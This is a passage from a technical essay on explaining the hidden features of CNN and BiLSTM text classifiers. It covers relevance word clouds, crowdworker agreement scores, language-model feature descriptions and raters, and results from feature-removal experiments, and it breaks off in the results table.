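Each BiLSTM feature has two word clouds because its value can be positive or negative. The positive-relevance cloud contains the three words with the highest positive relevance from every training text, which raised the feature's value. The negative-relevance cloud contains the three words with the most negative relevance from every text, which lowered it. A network with 30 features therefore has 60 clouds.

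Suppose a feature has the value 0.34 on the invented review "The soup was cold but our waiter was lovely and the dessert was delicious." This value is made up of 0.31 for "delicious", 0.22 for "lovely", 0.06 for "dessert", −0.02 for "soup", −0.05 for "but" and −0.18 for "cold". The procedure adds "delicious", "lovely" and "dessert" to the positive-relevance cloud, and "cold", "but" and "soup" to the negative-relevance cloud. "Dessert" and "soup" are included mostly because the procedure takes three words for each cloud.

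The 500 Yelp reviews can add at most 1,500 words to each cloud, and the 100 Amazon reviews at most 300. Some reviews add fewer than three words, because a forward unit that peaks at the second word of a review can divide its value between only two words. The paper doesn't specify what sets the type size in the BiLSTM clouds. If it is the number of times the procedure picked a word, a common word with modest scores can look more important than a rare word with high scores.

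A CNN feature needs only one cloud. For each training text, the cloud shows the run of two, three or four words that max-pooling selected, sized according to the feature's value. One cloud in the paper, for a filter that covers two words, contains "love love", "love my" and "loves his".

This is nearly a full record of what the feature did on the training texts, because the winning run alone determines the feature's value. A complete list of the winning runs and their values would contain every number that the filter passed to the output layer. A drawn cloud is slightly less complete because it only has room for the prominent runs.

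The cloud also leaves out runs that did not score highest in their text. In a classifier for reviews of electronics, Jacovi and colleagues found a filter that scored "is surprisingly good" at 9.42 and "is not good" at 1.70, because "not" in the middle position contributed −3.4. The filter serves partly to give negated praise a low score, but runs with low scores seldom appear in the cloud. Jacovi and colleagues therefore propose listing, next to each top run, the low-scoring runs that differ from it by one word.

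Unlike the CNN cloud, the BiLSTM clouds include words that lowered the feature's value. In most other ways they are much less complete. They keep at most six words from each text and leave out the words' order, their neighbours and the feature's value. "Delicious" also has no fixed effect on a BiLSTM feature. Its score depends on the other words the network has processed, so nobody could work out the feature's value on a text from the words in the clouds.

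### Lists for classes, contexts for units, phrases for rules

Lists of relevant words are older than *FIND*, but they usually describe a class. In *What is Relevant in a Text Document?*, Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016) trained CNNs to sort newsgroup posts into 20 topics. They ran LRP from the score of one topic on all 7,532 test posts and kept the thirty most relevant words. For the topic of space, the list begins with "spacecraft", "orbit" and "NASA". Some of the top words never occurred in the training posts, so a summary drawn from those posts couldn't show that the network uses them. The network could use them only because their embeddings resemble those of words it had seen.

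A class list adds up the contributions of all the features, so it doesn't show which feature responded to "orbit". It also ranks the words of all texts together instead of taking a fixed number from each. This keeps out texts with weak evidence, but one odd text can have a large effect. In the same paper, the medicine list for a simpler classifier based on word counts included "she", which one post used 18 times. With a quota of three words per text, that post would have had no more influence than any other.

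Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2016), in *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks*, also described single units, but they ranked phrases by activation instead of relevance. They ran image captions through a recurrent network, recorded every unit's value after every word, and printed the phrases that ended where each unit's value was highest, which they called its top K contexts. One unit's top contexts included "other cars driving" and "watches cars racing", so it seems to respond to a vehicle followed by a verb of motion. A reader given a word list containing "cars", "driving" and "racing" would probably guess only that the unit has something to do with cars.

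Contexts show where a unit's value is high but not which earlier words made it high. Another unit in the same network rose a little at "broccoli", fell during "on a", rose again at "plate" and peaked at "potatoes". Relevance can attribute part of that peak to "broccoli", while a ranking by activation only records that the peak came at "potatoes". Kádár and colleagues also warn that in bidirectional networks the contexts of the backward half may be hard to interpret. This would affect 15 of the 30 features in *FIND*. A plain word list avoids this difficulty only because it has no word order.

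A relevance method can also produce phrases. In *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, Murdoch and Szlam (2017) split the exponential of each class score, $e^{s_k}$, into a product with one factor per word. They then searched for phrases of one to five words with consistently large factors. A phrase's score for the positive class is its average contribution to that class divided by its average contribution to the negative class, where both averages cover every occurrence of the phrase. This is stricter than pooling the top three words of each text, which counts only the occurrences where a word scored high.

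Their phrases for negative Yelp reviews include "won't be back" and "not worth the money", so the phrases keep some negation. To test whether the phrases were enough to classify with, they used a simple program that went down the list, found the first phrase that occurred in the review, and returned its class. It was right on 86.5% of Yelp reviews, compared with 95.3% for the LSTM. Part of the gap is because the program stops at the first match. The bag-of-words classifier of Maheswaranathan and colleagues, which uses every word, came much closer to the accuracy of their own LSTM.

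### Negation

In their 2019 comparison of explanation methods, Arras and colleagues measured the relevance of each word in phrases like "not good". They used the BiLSTM for film reviews and computed relevance to the negative class, which the network had predicted. On average, the negation had a relevance of 2.5, which supported the negative class, and the positive word had a relevance of −1.4, which counted against it.

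The averages cover 213 two-word phrases. "Not" and "good" stand for groups of words here, and the negations used were "neither", "never", "nobody", "none" and "nor". The initial set had eight negations, with which the network classified 60% of the phrases as negative, 26% as neutral and 14% as positive. The final set leaves out the negations that the network often missed, so the scores describe negation when the network handles it well.

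These are scores for a class, and a single hidden feature might divide its value among the words differently. But if a feature that counts towards the negative class follows the same pattern, "never" goes into its positive-relevance cloud and "good" into its negative-relevance cloud. "Good" also goes there when a review simply praises the food, because praise lowers such a feature. The two clouds would therefore look the same whether the feature detects negated praise or only adds a fixed amount for "never" and subtracts a fixed amount for "good". People might still guess the right class from the clouds, but they couldn't tell whether the network had combined the words.

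Intensifiers are even less informative. "Very" had a relevance of 1.1 towards the "very positive" class in phrases like "very good", and 0.8 towards the "very negative" class in phrases like "very bad". Its class depends on the word that follows, so a reader learns almost nothing from seeing "very" in a cloud.

Listing words separately loses nothing about how the network uses them together if the network never combined them. When Arras and colleagues put negations in front of negative words, as in "not bad", the network classified 81% of the phrases as negative, 18% as very negative and only 1% as neutral. A list with "not" and "bad" as separate entries would be a fair description of this network.

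Keeping three or four words together preserves "not good", but it can miss a reversal in the next clause. Murdoch and Szlam give examples that the LSTM classified correctly and their phrase program did not. In one, a review calls its film's topic a great subject and then complains that Hollywood wasted it. The program matched "is a great" and classified the review as positive.

### Texts on which the feature is barely active

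The BiLSTM procedure takes three words from a text even if the feature's value there is only 0.01. Suppose a feature has high values on 100 of the 500 reviews, where it responds to complaints about waiting, and stays near zero on the other 400. Up to 1,200 of the 1,500 words in its positive-relevance cloud then come from those 400 reviews. If those words are mostly "food" and "place", which occur in nearly every restaurant review, they may crowd out "waited" and "slow".

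CNNs have a similar problem, because max-pooling always selects something. Jacovi and colleagues distinguish deliberate runs, which are selected because the filter scores them highly, from accidental ones, which are selected only because nothing else scored higher. In their example, a review praises a product for fitting perfectly. It contained nothing for the negative-class filters to detect, but one of them still selected "looking and offers". Such runs appear in small type in a CNN cloud, because type size increases with the feature's value.

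The same fix wouldn't quite work for a BiLSTM, where a feature's value can be small even when individual words have large relevance scores. If "delicious" contributes 0.50 and "cold" −0.48, the feature's value is 0.02, yet both words had a strong effect. It would be better to size each word by its own relevance, or to require a minimum relevance for a word to enter the cloud. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues don't describe such a minimum.

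### Several patterns in one feature

One feature can respond to unrelated things. Jacovi and colleagues studied this in CNNs by taking the runs of words that a filter scores highly and grouping them by which word positions supply the score. For one filter in a Yelp classifier, they found two groups. The larger, with 83% of the runs, contains phrases like "was super intriguing" and "am so grateful", where the last word contributes most. The other 17% begin with "go wrong", and those two words contribute nearly all of the score.

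This filter counts towards the positive class, and "go wrong" belongs there because on Yelp the phrase almost always follows "can't" or "won't". A three-word window that starts at "go" leaves out the negation, so anyone who saw the phrase in a word cloud would probably take it for a complaint, or for a sign that the filter had learned something false.

Several patterns are harder to separate in a BiLSTM cloud, because a BiLSTM has no fixed word positions to group by and pooling discards which words came from the same text. Suppose a feature responds to "rude" with "waiter" in some reviews and to "cold" with "soup" in others. The cloud shows all four words but not which ones occurred together. Keeping each text's top three words together and grouping the texts by them would be easy, and it would at least recover patterns that rarely occur in the same review.

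### Summaries that depend on the texts

A summary also depends on the texts it comes from. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found the sentences that most activate single neurons in BERT, a large language model that they had not trained further for any task. Among questions from the website Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, they began with dates. In a collection of novels, they described people pulling out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

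Two annotators judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set held a neuron's top sentences or a random selection. Both found a pattern in 20 of the 25 neuron sets but in only 4 of the 29 random sets, so a neuron's top sentences usually did have something in common. But the pattern changed with the collection of text the sentences came from. Across four collections, Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

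Their two main reasons are that BERT represents the four collections in separate regions of its vector space, and that it places similar sentences close together within each region. The ten sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be neighbours with something in common. This happens even for directions that mean nothing in particular. Both annotators found a pattern in 27 of the 33 sets for random directions, which blend all the neurons.

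That result weakens the case for describing hidden features one at a time. The output layer gives no reason to prefer single features to blends of them, and neither does a readable summary if random blends have equally readable ones. It is unclear whether this holds for the networks in *FIND*. Their features come from training on one task and one kind of text, which could make them more consistent than BERT's neurons. A fairly easy check would be to draw word clouds for random blends of the 30 features and see whether people find them harder to read than the clouds for single features.

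Real texts also limit what a summary can contain. For each filter in their electronics classifier, Jacovi and colleagues compared the highest-scoring run of words in the reviews with the highest-scoring run they could build by choosing the top word for every position. The real runs scored 30% lower on average. For one filter, the best real run was "poorly designed junk", at 7.31, while "poorly displaying landfill" would score 10.28. Reviewers don't write phrases like the second one, so a summary loses little by leaving it out. But the words a filter scores highest can be quite different from the words in its cloud.

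### One cloud instead of two

Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni doubted their own word clouds for BiLSTM features. They wrote that three top words on each side might not explain a feature accurately, and they named two possible improvements. One is a better display, such as LSTMVis, an interactive tool for following hidden states through a text. The other is to use ReLU instead of tanh in the LSTM's cells, so that features could never be negative and each would need only one cloud. They report no experiments with either, and their released code handles only CNNs, though they plan to add BiLSTMs.

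ReLU would halve the number of clouds that people have to judge, but it wouldn't remove negative relevance. A feature with the value 0.4 can still be the sum of 0.7 from some words and −0.3 from others, and a single cloud would leave out the words that contribute −0.3, as the CNN cloud leaves out "not".

If ReLU also replaces tanh in the formula for new content, a word like "but" could lower the memory only by closing the forget gate. The signal-takes-all rule assigns the word no relevance for that, so no cloud could show this evidence against the feature.

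### Descriptions written by language models

Large language models have far too many hidden units for people to study word clouds one by one. Since 2023, researchers have had another language model read the top examples and write a description. They usually apply this method to single neurons or to the output of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal vector as a combination of a few directions out of many thousands. In this work, "feature" means any such neuron or direction. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) reports that the method has since covered millions of features.

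The examples contain more information than a word cloud. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the describing model up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the range of non-zero activations. Each example includes up to 32 tokens of preceding text, which preserves local negation. The examples from the lower quarters show how the feature behaves when it is weakly active. But the examples don't show how much each preceding word contributed to the activation, so the describing model has to infer which ones mattered.

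Even so, recent work has found that these descriptions miss a good deal, and word clouds have several of the same problems. *Circuit Insights* (2025) reports that when a feature has several patterns, the description tends to cover whichever one dominates the top examples. To avoid this, it samples from the whole range of activations and groups the examples by the internal computation that produced them. *SAGE* (2025) has a language model propose several explanations, test them on the network and revise them, because descriptions written in one pass often go unchecked.

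Such checks can fail badly. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that a public database had labelled as web development instructions, but texts written to fit that label didn't activate it at all. Another feature was labelled "third-person singular verbs" but responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. Both labels were too broad, though they probably looked reasonable next to the top examples.

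Another approach is to generate examples instead of searching for them. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) uses a model that writes texts to activate a given direction. The best of eight attempts activated 89% of 512 features. For 31%, it exceeded the strongest activation in a corpus of 10 million tokens, so the top corpus examples for those features fell short of the strongest activation possible. SAEVerbalizer translates a feature's direction into a description without any examples.

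All the example-based methods describe what activates a feature, but a feature also affects what the model does next. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a feature that is active mainly in sentences about business and competition. Amplifying this feature made the model write more about war. Only the two facts together suggest that the feature is for expressions like "trade war" and "bidding war".

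They tried two ways to describe the effect. The first multiplies the feature's direction $\mathbf{v}_f$, after a normalisation step, by the table $W_U$ that the model uses to score every token in its vocabulary:

$$\mathbf{w} = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{v}_f)$$

One method takes the tokens with the highest and lowest entries in $\mathbf{w}$, which are those the feature promotes and suppresses most. A second method runs the model on random texts with the feature amplified and records which tokens' scores change most. In both cases, a language model turns these tokens into a description.

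Descriptions based on top inputs predicted what activates a feature better than descriptions from the vocabulary table did. For neurons in Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, they succeeded in 85.6% of cases, against 71.2%. They were worse at predicting a feature's effect on the model's text. For one set of Gemma-2 features, a judge used the descriptions to pick which of three texts the model had written with the feature amplified. The judge was right 49.2% of the time with input-based descriptions and 56.5% with those from the vocabulary table, compared with 33% for guessing. Combining inputs and outputs generally worked best on both tests.

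In a text classifier, the output side is much simpler, since it is just column $i$ of $\mathbf{W}$. The word clouds don't include these weights, so we can ask people who see only the clouds which class the words suggest, then compare their answers with the weights.

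## Agreement: how raters' readings are compared with the learned weights

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to read their word clouds. For the restaurant reviews, each question showed one cloud and asked whether it conveyed positive or negative sentiment. Ten workers answered each question, choosing from "mostly positive", "partially positive", "neither", "partially negative" and "mostly negative". They saw only the cloud, so they couldn't know which class the model used the feature for.

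The researchers then scored each answer against the output weights. If the worker chose the class that the feature supports in $\mathbf{W}$, "mostly" earns 2 points and "partially" earns 1. If the worker chose the other class, the same answers score −2 and −1. "Neither" scores 0. A CNN feature's agreement score is the average over the ten workers. If we code the answers from 2 (mostly positive) to −2 (mostly negative) and call their average $\bar{a}_i$, the score is

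$$A_i = \mathrm{sign}(W_{\mathrm{pos},i} - W_{\mathrm{neg},i})\;\bar{a}_i.$$

This compares the workers' answers with the model's, whether or not the model is right. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni had already scored explanations this way in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (2019), where people guessed the class of a text from the fragments that an explanation method picked out. If the classifier was wrong, the method earned points when people guessed the same wrong class.

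The agreement score also doesn't show whether the workers agreed with one another. A score of 1.2 could come from two workers who answered "mostly" and eight who answered "partially", all for the right class, or from eight who answered "mostly" for the right class and two who answered "mostly" for the wrong one. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues report averages but no measure of agreement among the workers.

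### Two clouds, one score

Workers judged the two clouds of a BiLSTM feature in separate questions. The cloud of words that raised the feature should suggest the class that the feature supports, and the cloud of words that lowered it should suggest the opposite class. The feature's agreement score is the sum of the two clouds' scores, so it runs from −4 to 4:

$$A_i = \mathrm{sign}(W_{\mathrm{pos},i} - W_{\mathrm{neg},i})\;(\bar{a}_i^{\,\mathrm{raised}} - \bar{a}_i^{\,\mathrm{lowered}})$$

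As an invented example, a feature has a weight of −0.20 for positive and 0.30 for negative, so it supports the negative class. The words that raised it are mainly "rude", "waited", "cold" and "manager". Six workers call its word cloud mostly negative, three call it partially negative and one answers "neither". The cloud's score is (6 × 2 + 3 × 1 + 0) / 10 = 1.5.

The words that lowered the feature are mainly "delicious", "friendly", "great" and "food", and positive readings of this cloud add to its score. Four workers rate it mostly positive, three partially positive, two neither and one partially negative. Its score is (4 × 2 + 3 × 1 + 0 − 1) / 10 = 1.0, and the feature's agreement score is 2.5.

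The score is a difference between the readings of a feature's two clouds, so the feature gets 0 if both clouds look equally positive, however strongly each seems to point to a class. This could happen easily in restaurant reviews if common words like "great" and "food" are prominent in both clouds. Workers who saw the clouds side by side could ignore the shared words and look at the rest. One task in the 2019 paper showed people the evidence for and against a prediction together, but the BiLSTM questions showed the two clouds separately.

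### Four product categories

For the Amazon reviews, workers chose the product category that was related to most of the text in the cloud, or "None". Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues left out the distinction between "mostly" and "partially" here, because it would have made nine options. They also scored the answers differently. They rescaled the four weights in the feature's column so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1,

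$$n_k = \frac{W_{ki} - \min_j W_{ji}}{\max_j W_{ji} - \min_j W_{ji}},$$

and gave the feature the value $n_k$ of the class that the worker chose. "None" scores 0.

Suppose a feature has the weights 0.30 for clothing, 0.20 for toys, 0.05 for office products and −0.20 for music. The rescaled values are 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0. If six workers choose clothing, two choose toys, one chooses office products and one chooses "None", the average is (6 × 1 + 2 × 0.8 + 0.5 + 0) / 10 = 0.81.

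These scores can't be negative, so choosing the class with the lowest weight lowers the score no more than choosing "None". A bigger problem is that random guesses can give some features high scores. A feature with the weights 0.30, 0.28, 0.27 and −0.20 mostly counts against one class, and workers who pick one of the four categories at random would give it about 0.73. A feature with the weights 0.30, −0.18, −0.19 and −0.20 clearly marks a single class, but random guesses would give it only about 0.27. If five workers read the second feature correctly and the other five answered "None", it would score 0.5 and still rank below the first.

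### From scores to ranks

For each task, the researchers trained three networks from different random starting points. In each network, they sorted the thirty features by agreement score and called the top ten rank A, the middle ten rank B and the bottom ten rank C. They expected rank A features to be the most useful and rank C features to be the least useful, possibly even harming performance.

The paper shows a CNN feature from each rank for the restaurant reviews. The rank A feature scored 2.0, so all ten workers must have answered "mostly" for the right class. The rank B feature has weights of 0.137 for positive and −0.135 for negative, and it scored 1.2. Workers read it as positive, which Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues think was probably because of the word "delicious". Since rank B is the middle group, at least ten other features in the same network scored 1.2 or more. A feature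 can therefore be in rank B even if people read it quite well.

The model used the feature from rank C, the one with the weights 0.209 and 0.385, as evidence for negative. The feature's agreement score was −0.7, so the average answer was 0.7 points towards positive.

The ranks are relative, and features that hardly differ can receive different ranks. If the ten answers to a question have a standard deviation of 1, their average has a standard error of about 0.32, and the sum of the averages for two clouds has a standard error of about 0.45. Features a few tenths apart could easily change places if ten other workers answered. The removal experiments used whole groups of ten, which should reduce this problem, since most features in a group are not next to a border with another group.

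### Direction and size of a weight

In the two-class task, the agreement score uses only the direction of the weight difference, not its size, which affects how strongly the feature can influence a prediction.

Suppose a CNN feature's word cloud is dominated by "delicious", "amazing" and "perfect", and the feature's weights are 0.011 for positive and 0.009 for negative. All ten workers call the cloud mostly positive, so the feature scores 2.0. A second feature has a less clear cloud and scores 1.1, but its weights are 0.45 and −0.40. When both features have the value 0.9, the first raises the positive score relative to the negative score by 0.0018, and the second raises it by 0.765. The first feature ranks higher even though removing it would change almost nothing.

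This is an extreme case. Training usually gives more weight to a feature that separates the classes well, so clear features may tend to have large weights. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues give the weights of only two features, too few to judge how closely clarity and weight correlate in their networks.

A feature's influence depends on how much its value varies between texts as well as on the size of its weights, because a feature with the same value on every text only adds a constant to each class score. BiLSTM features all lie between −1 and 1, so their weights are roughly comparable, but CNN features have no upper limit, so even a small weight can have a large effect.

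The four-class rule partly accounts for the size of the weights, because choosing a class with a weight close to the highest earns nearly full points. But the rescaling removes the overall size of the column, so dividing all four weights by 100 would not change the points any answer earns.

In a later study, *Argumentative Explanations for Pattern-Based Text Classifiers* (2022), five Mechanical Turk workers judged patterns and phrases on the same scale from 2 to −2. The researchers averaged the answers instead of converting them into agreement with a class, and compared the averages with the scores from the machine's explanations. The comparison therefore kept the strength of both, so a weak machine score could be compared with a weak human reading.

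### Words that lower a feature

Under the rule for BiLSTMs, words that lower a feature count as evidence for the opposite class. With two classes, this correctly describes the model. In the example above, the feature's weight for negative is 0.50 higher than its weight for positive. If "delicious" has a relevance of −0.18 to this feature, it changes the negative score relative to the positive score by −0.18 × 0.50 = −0.09, so the word counts towards positive through this feature.

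But workers judge what the words convey, and a word that isn't praise can still lower a feature that responds to complaints. Suppose a feature responds to complaints about service and supports the negative class. "Rude", "ignored" and "waited" raise it, while "bland", "soggy" and "overcooked" lower it, because complaints about food often appear in reviews that don't mention the staff. Workers read both clouds as negative, so the first scores 1.8 and the second −1.6, for a total of 0.2. A vaguer feature whose clouds score 0.8 and 0.7 would rank well above it.

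The low score comes entirely from the assumption that what lowers a negative feature must look positive. The workers made no mistake, and the feature could be very useful. "Bland" reduces the negative lead a little through this feature, but other features can add far more to that lead.

It is hard to know how common such features are. A two-class network has little need to separate complaints about service from complaints about food. If the BiLSTMs mainly track the running balance of praise and complaint, as Maheswaranathan and colleagues found for other sentiment networks, most words that lower a complaint feature would be praise, and the rule would work well.

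Filler words are probably a more common problem. A feature that responds to complaints and little else will have words like "table" and "menu" in its other cloud. If workers read the complaint cloud perfectly and answer "neither" for the filler, the feature scores 2 + 0 = 2. That is lower than the earlier example's 2.5, even though this feature's main cloud is clearer.

With four categories, music has no single opposite class, so words that lower a music feature could come from reviews of clothing, toys or office products. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues used BiLSTMs for this task too, but they state the opposite-class rule only in general terms and don't explain how they scored these clouds.

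### What a low score can mean

A low score may come from a bad summary. Jacovi and colleagues' "go wrong" filter would probably score low because its word cloud leaves out the "can't" or "won't" that turns the phrase into praise.

The feature may also have learned noise. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues trained on small sets of reviews so that some features would learn useful patterns and others would overfit. If a cloud consists of street names that happened to occur in complaints, the right answer is "neither", and a score near 0 is accurate.

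Or the raters may be wrong. They may have rushed, misread the words or noticed only the largest one.

The individual answers would help to separate these cases. In *ProxAnn*, Hoyle, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues (2025) studied topic models, which sort documents into themes and represent each theme by a list of words. People read the words and some documents from one theme, named it, and rated how well other documents fitted it. Themes that people disagreed about tended to be too broad or to mix several subjects. When people agreed with one another but not with the topic model, the model was more likely to be at fault.

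By analogy, a score near 0 from five strong votes for each class suggests a mixed feature, and ten answers of "neither" suggest an empty one. The analogy is weaker for strongly negative scores because people in *ProxAnn* read whole documents, while a worker who sees only "go wrong" cannot know that "can't" is missing. All ten workers could agree on the wrong class because of the summary, even though the model used the feature sensibly.

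### How people read lists of words

Research on topic models offers the most evidence about how people read such lists. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (2021) describes the two usual ways to measure whether a list makes sense to people. They either rate the list directly, usually on a three-point scale, or look for an intruder, a word added from elsewhere.

Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues introduced the intruder task in *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009). They mixed the five most probable words of a topic with one word that was improbable there but probable in another topic. Eight Mechanical Turk workers then chose the word that didn't belong. If the five words have a common theme, the intruder should be easy to spot, so the share of workers who find it measures how coherent the topic is.

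In one topic from the *New York Times*, the words included "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight workers chose "taxis" as the word that didn't belong, although the topic model had included it in the topic. Readers seem to form an impression from the majority of the words and treat the rest as mistakes. If people read word clouds this way, and a feature responds both to rude staff and to an unrelated pattern, their score may reflect only one of the two.

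Chang and colleagues also compared the workers' results with how well each topic model predicted unseen text. The correlated topic model usually predicted best, but people found its topics the least coherent. Readability and usefulness can therefore differ. The intruder task doesn't test agreement with output weights, though, so a coherent list of complaints would pass even if the classifier used it as evidence for praise.

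People find it harder to tell whether a list has one theme or two than to spot an intruder, a word that does not belong. Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, gave both tasks to philosophy students, using topics from philosophy of science journals. Five students looked for intruders and agreed with a kappa of 0.688, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Five others saw eight words and decided whether they came from one topic or two. Their kappa was only 0.270, even though bold type showed how the words would divide if there were two topics. This was a hard version of the task, because the researchers chose the most similar topics to mix. The two halves of a mixed cloud may be just as similar when both consist of complaints.

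Hingmire, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Objectifying the Subjective*, asked 36 people to each explain their readings of five topics, with 25 words per topic. Many settled on a few prominent words and then interpreted the rest to fit them. One participant took the meaning of a topic from its first two words and would have considered another label if a different word had been at the top. When shown a topic with "lock", "thread" and "transaction", one person thought of a university course on operating systems and another of databases.

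The largest word in a word cloud probably has the same effect as the first word in a list. This fits the suspicion that "delicious" strongly influenced how raters read the rank B feature. The reliability of people's ratings in that study also varied widely between topics, from 0.45 for one about freedom and religion to 0.96 for one about student loans. Ten raters may therefore be plenty for some clouds but too few for others.

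A word's appearance also affects raters' readings. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short review sentences with words highlighted in red. A stronger red supposedly meant that the word had mattered more to a sentiment classifier, but the researchers had assigned the colours at random. Workers rated the importance of one word per sentence from 1 to 7.

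Colour had by far the strongest effect on the ratings, so people mostly understood the display. But their ratings also rose with word length, up to about eight letters, and words with strong sentiment got higher ratings than their colour justified. Schuff and colleagues think people partly rated how much a word would matter to them instead of how much it mattered to the model. The length effect appeared again in a German study and in one with real relevance scores, but the sentiment effect did not reappear in the study with real scores. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) confirmed the length effect with Wikipedia texts.

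*FIND* avoids part of this problem by asking workers what sentiment the cloud conveys. They are supposed to use their own judgement, and the comparison with the model comes later. But a cloud gives a long word more space than a short one in the same type size, so "disappointed" may affect a reader's impression more than "bad". Schuff and colleagues found that bar charts removed the effect of word length, so a plain list with a bar beside each word might be a better display.

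### Language models as raters

Rating BiLSTM features takes a lot of human work. Three networks with 60 clouds each and ten workers per cloud require 1,800 answers for one task. Researchers now often give this kind of work to a language model. For example, *Similar but Not Redundant* (2026), a paper on topic models, uses one to rate word lists from 1 to 3 and to find intruders.

In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested how well a language model can stand in for human raters of hidden features. They adapted the intruder task by showing four short texts that activated a feature and one, the intruder, that didn't. On 56 features of a small language model, people found the intruder 65% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.85, though people mostly found the features easier to interpret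 than the model did. The human raters were the researchers, who know far more about such features than a typical Mechanical Turk worker.

More recent comparisons are also encouraging. In *C²R* (2026), three people and GPT-5-mini predicted when features would be active. Their predictions matched 97.3% of the time, and their scores had a correlation of 0.74. The correlation is probably the better guide, because raters can match often just by giving the most common answer. *From Input to Output* (2026) compared an automated score for 40 feature descriptions with two researchers' ratings. The automated pass or fail decisions matched one researcher's on 38 descriptions and the other's on 37. The two researchers agreed on 37, so the automated score did about as well as a second person.

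Those raters had texts or descriptions to work with. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026), a language model was given only the tokens most closely tied to a feature, which is closer to the word cloud task. It judged whether the tokens had a common meaning, and its answers agreed with a formula based on the network's weights (kappa = 0.83). Liu and Deng didn't compare the model's answers or the formula's results with the judgments of human readers.

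None of these studies asked raters which class a word cloud suggests. Good average agreement can also hide the cases where people differ. Hingmire and colleagues had GPT-3.5, already an old model by then, rate the same topics as their participants. When given a description of the task, it rated four of the five topics from US Senate speeches "very related", including the two that people rated most and least consistently.

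Hoyle and colleagues found that the best language models did about as well as one randomly chosen human annotator on their task, but warn that such a model replaces only one person. Disagreement among several people is a strong sign of a poor topic, and their method doesn't reproduce that disagreement. Asking one model about a cloud ten times would give ten samples from the same rater, so the answers might all be identical even for a feature that human readers disagree about.

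## Importance: what happened when rated features were removed

The ranks A, B and C don't show whether the classifier needs the features in them, so Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues removed whole ranks and measured how much worse the classifier became. The importance of a group of features here is the classifier's performance with the group minus its performance without it.

### Switching features off

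The removal takes place in the output layer. Alongside $\mathbf{W}$ there is now a mask $\mathbf{Q}$, a table of the same shape that contains only ones and zeros:

$$\mathbf{p} = \mathrm{softmax}\big((\mathbf{W} \odot \mathbf{Q})\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}\big)$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies the two tables entry by entry. Every entry of $\mathbf{Q}$ starts at 1, which makes the formula the ordinary output layer. Setting column $i$ of $\mathbf{Q}$ to zero removes feature $i$. The extractor still computes $f_i$, but its weight for every class is now zero.

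They then freeze the extractor and retrain $\mathbf{W}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ on the original training texts, with $\mathbf{Q}$ fixed. The output layer of a two-class network has two weights for each of the 30 features, plus two constants, which makes 62 numbers. With ten features removed, 42 of these numbers still have an effect, and with twenty removed, 22 do. Because the extractor doesn't change, the remaining features respond to the same words as before, so the workers' readings of their word clouds still apply.

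The drop in performance after removing a feature measures how much the trained classifier relied on it. If the classifier is refitted after the removal, the drop instead measures how much useful information the other features can't supply. In the earlier invented example, removing the feature that responds to "cheap" reduced the lead of the negative class from 2.0 to 1.37. Refitting can then raise the weights of other features that respond to complaints, which might bring the lead back to 1.9. Removing a feature with large weights may therefore not reduce performance after refitting.

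Refitting also solves a problem with using zero as the "off" value. Zero is an ordinary value for a CNN feature, which is zero whenever its filter matches nothing. But a BiLSTM feature is a maximum over many words, so it might be close to 0.6 on every review. Zeroing its weights would then shift each class's score by about the same amount on every review. Some labels would change, making the feature look important even though it never helped to distinguish reviews. During refitting, the constants in $\mathbf{b}$ can compensate for this shift.

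The paper doesn't describe a control in which the original network was refitted with all 30 features in place, so the modified networks apparently had some extra training that the original didn't. That training could partly explain small differences from the original. Comparisons between one removal and another don't have this problem.

### What the ratings predict

If the word clouds describe the features correctly and people read them correctly, removing the rank A features should hurt the classifier most and removing the rank C features should hurt it least. If the rank C features are harmful, removing them should improve the classifier.

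Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues removed each rank alone and each pair of ranks, for six removals in total. Among the pairs, removing A and B should hurt performance most, and removing B and C should hurt it least. Removing a pair leaves only the ten features of the remaining rank, so it also shows how well the classifier can do with that rank alone.

The networks were trained on 500 Yelp reviews or 100 Amazon reviews and tested on 38,000 and 20,000 others, respectively. There were three networks of each kind for each task, and applying the six removals to each network produced 72 modified classifiers.

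Three ranks can come in six orders, so even if the ratings were worthless, the single removals would match the predicted order by chance about one time in six. The paired removals are not an independent check, because they involve the same features.

### The scores

The table gives the average macro F1 of the three networks on the test reviews.

| Removed | CNN, Yelp | CNN, Amazon | BiLSTM, Yelp | BiLSTM, Amazon |
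|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original) | 0.732 | 0.829 | 0.799 | 0.820 |
| A | 0.676 | 0.744 | 0.798 | 0.796 |
| B | 0.710 | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.801 |
| C | 0.743 | 0.821 | 0.793 | 0.817 |
| A and B | 0.599 | 0.556 | 0.763 | 0.734 |
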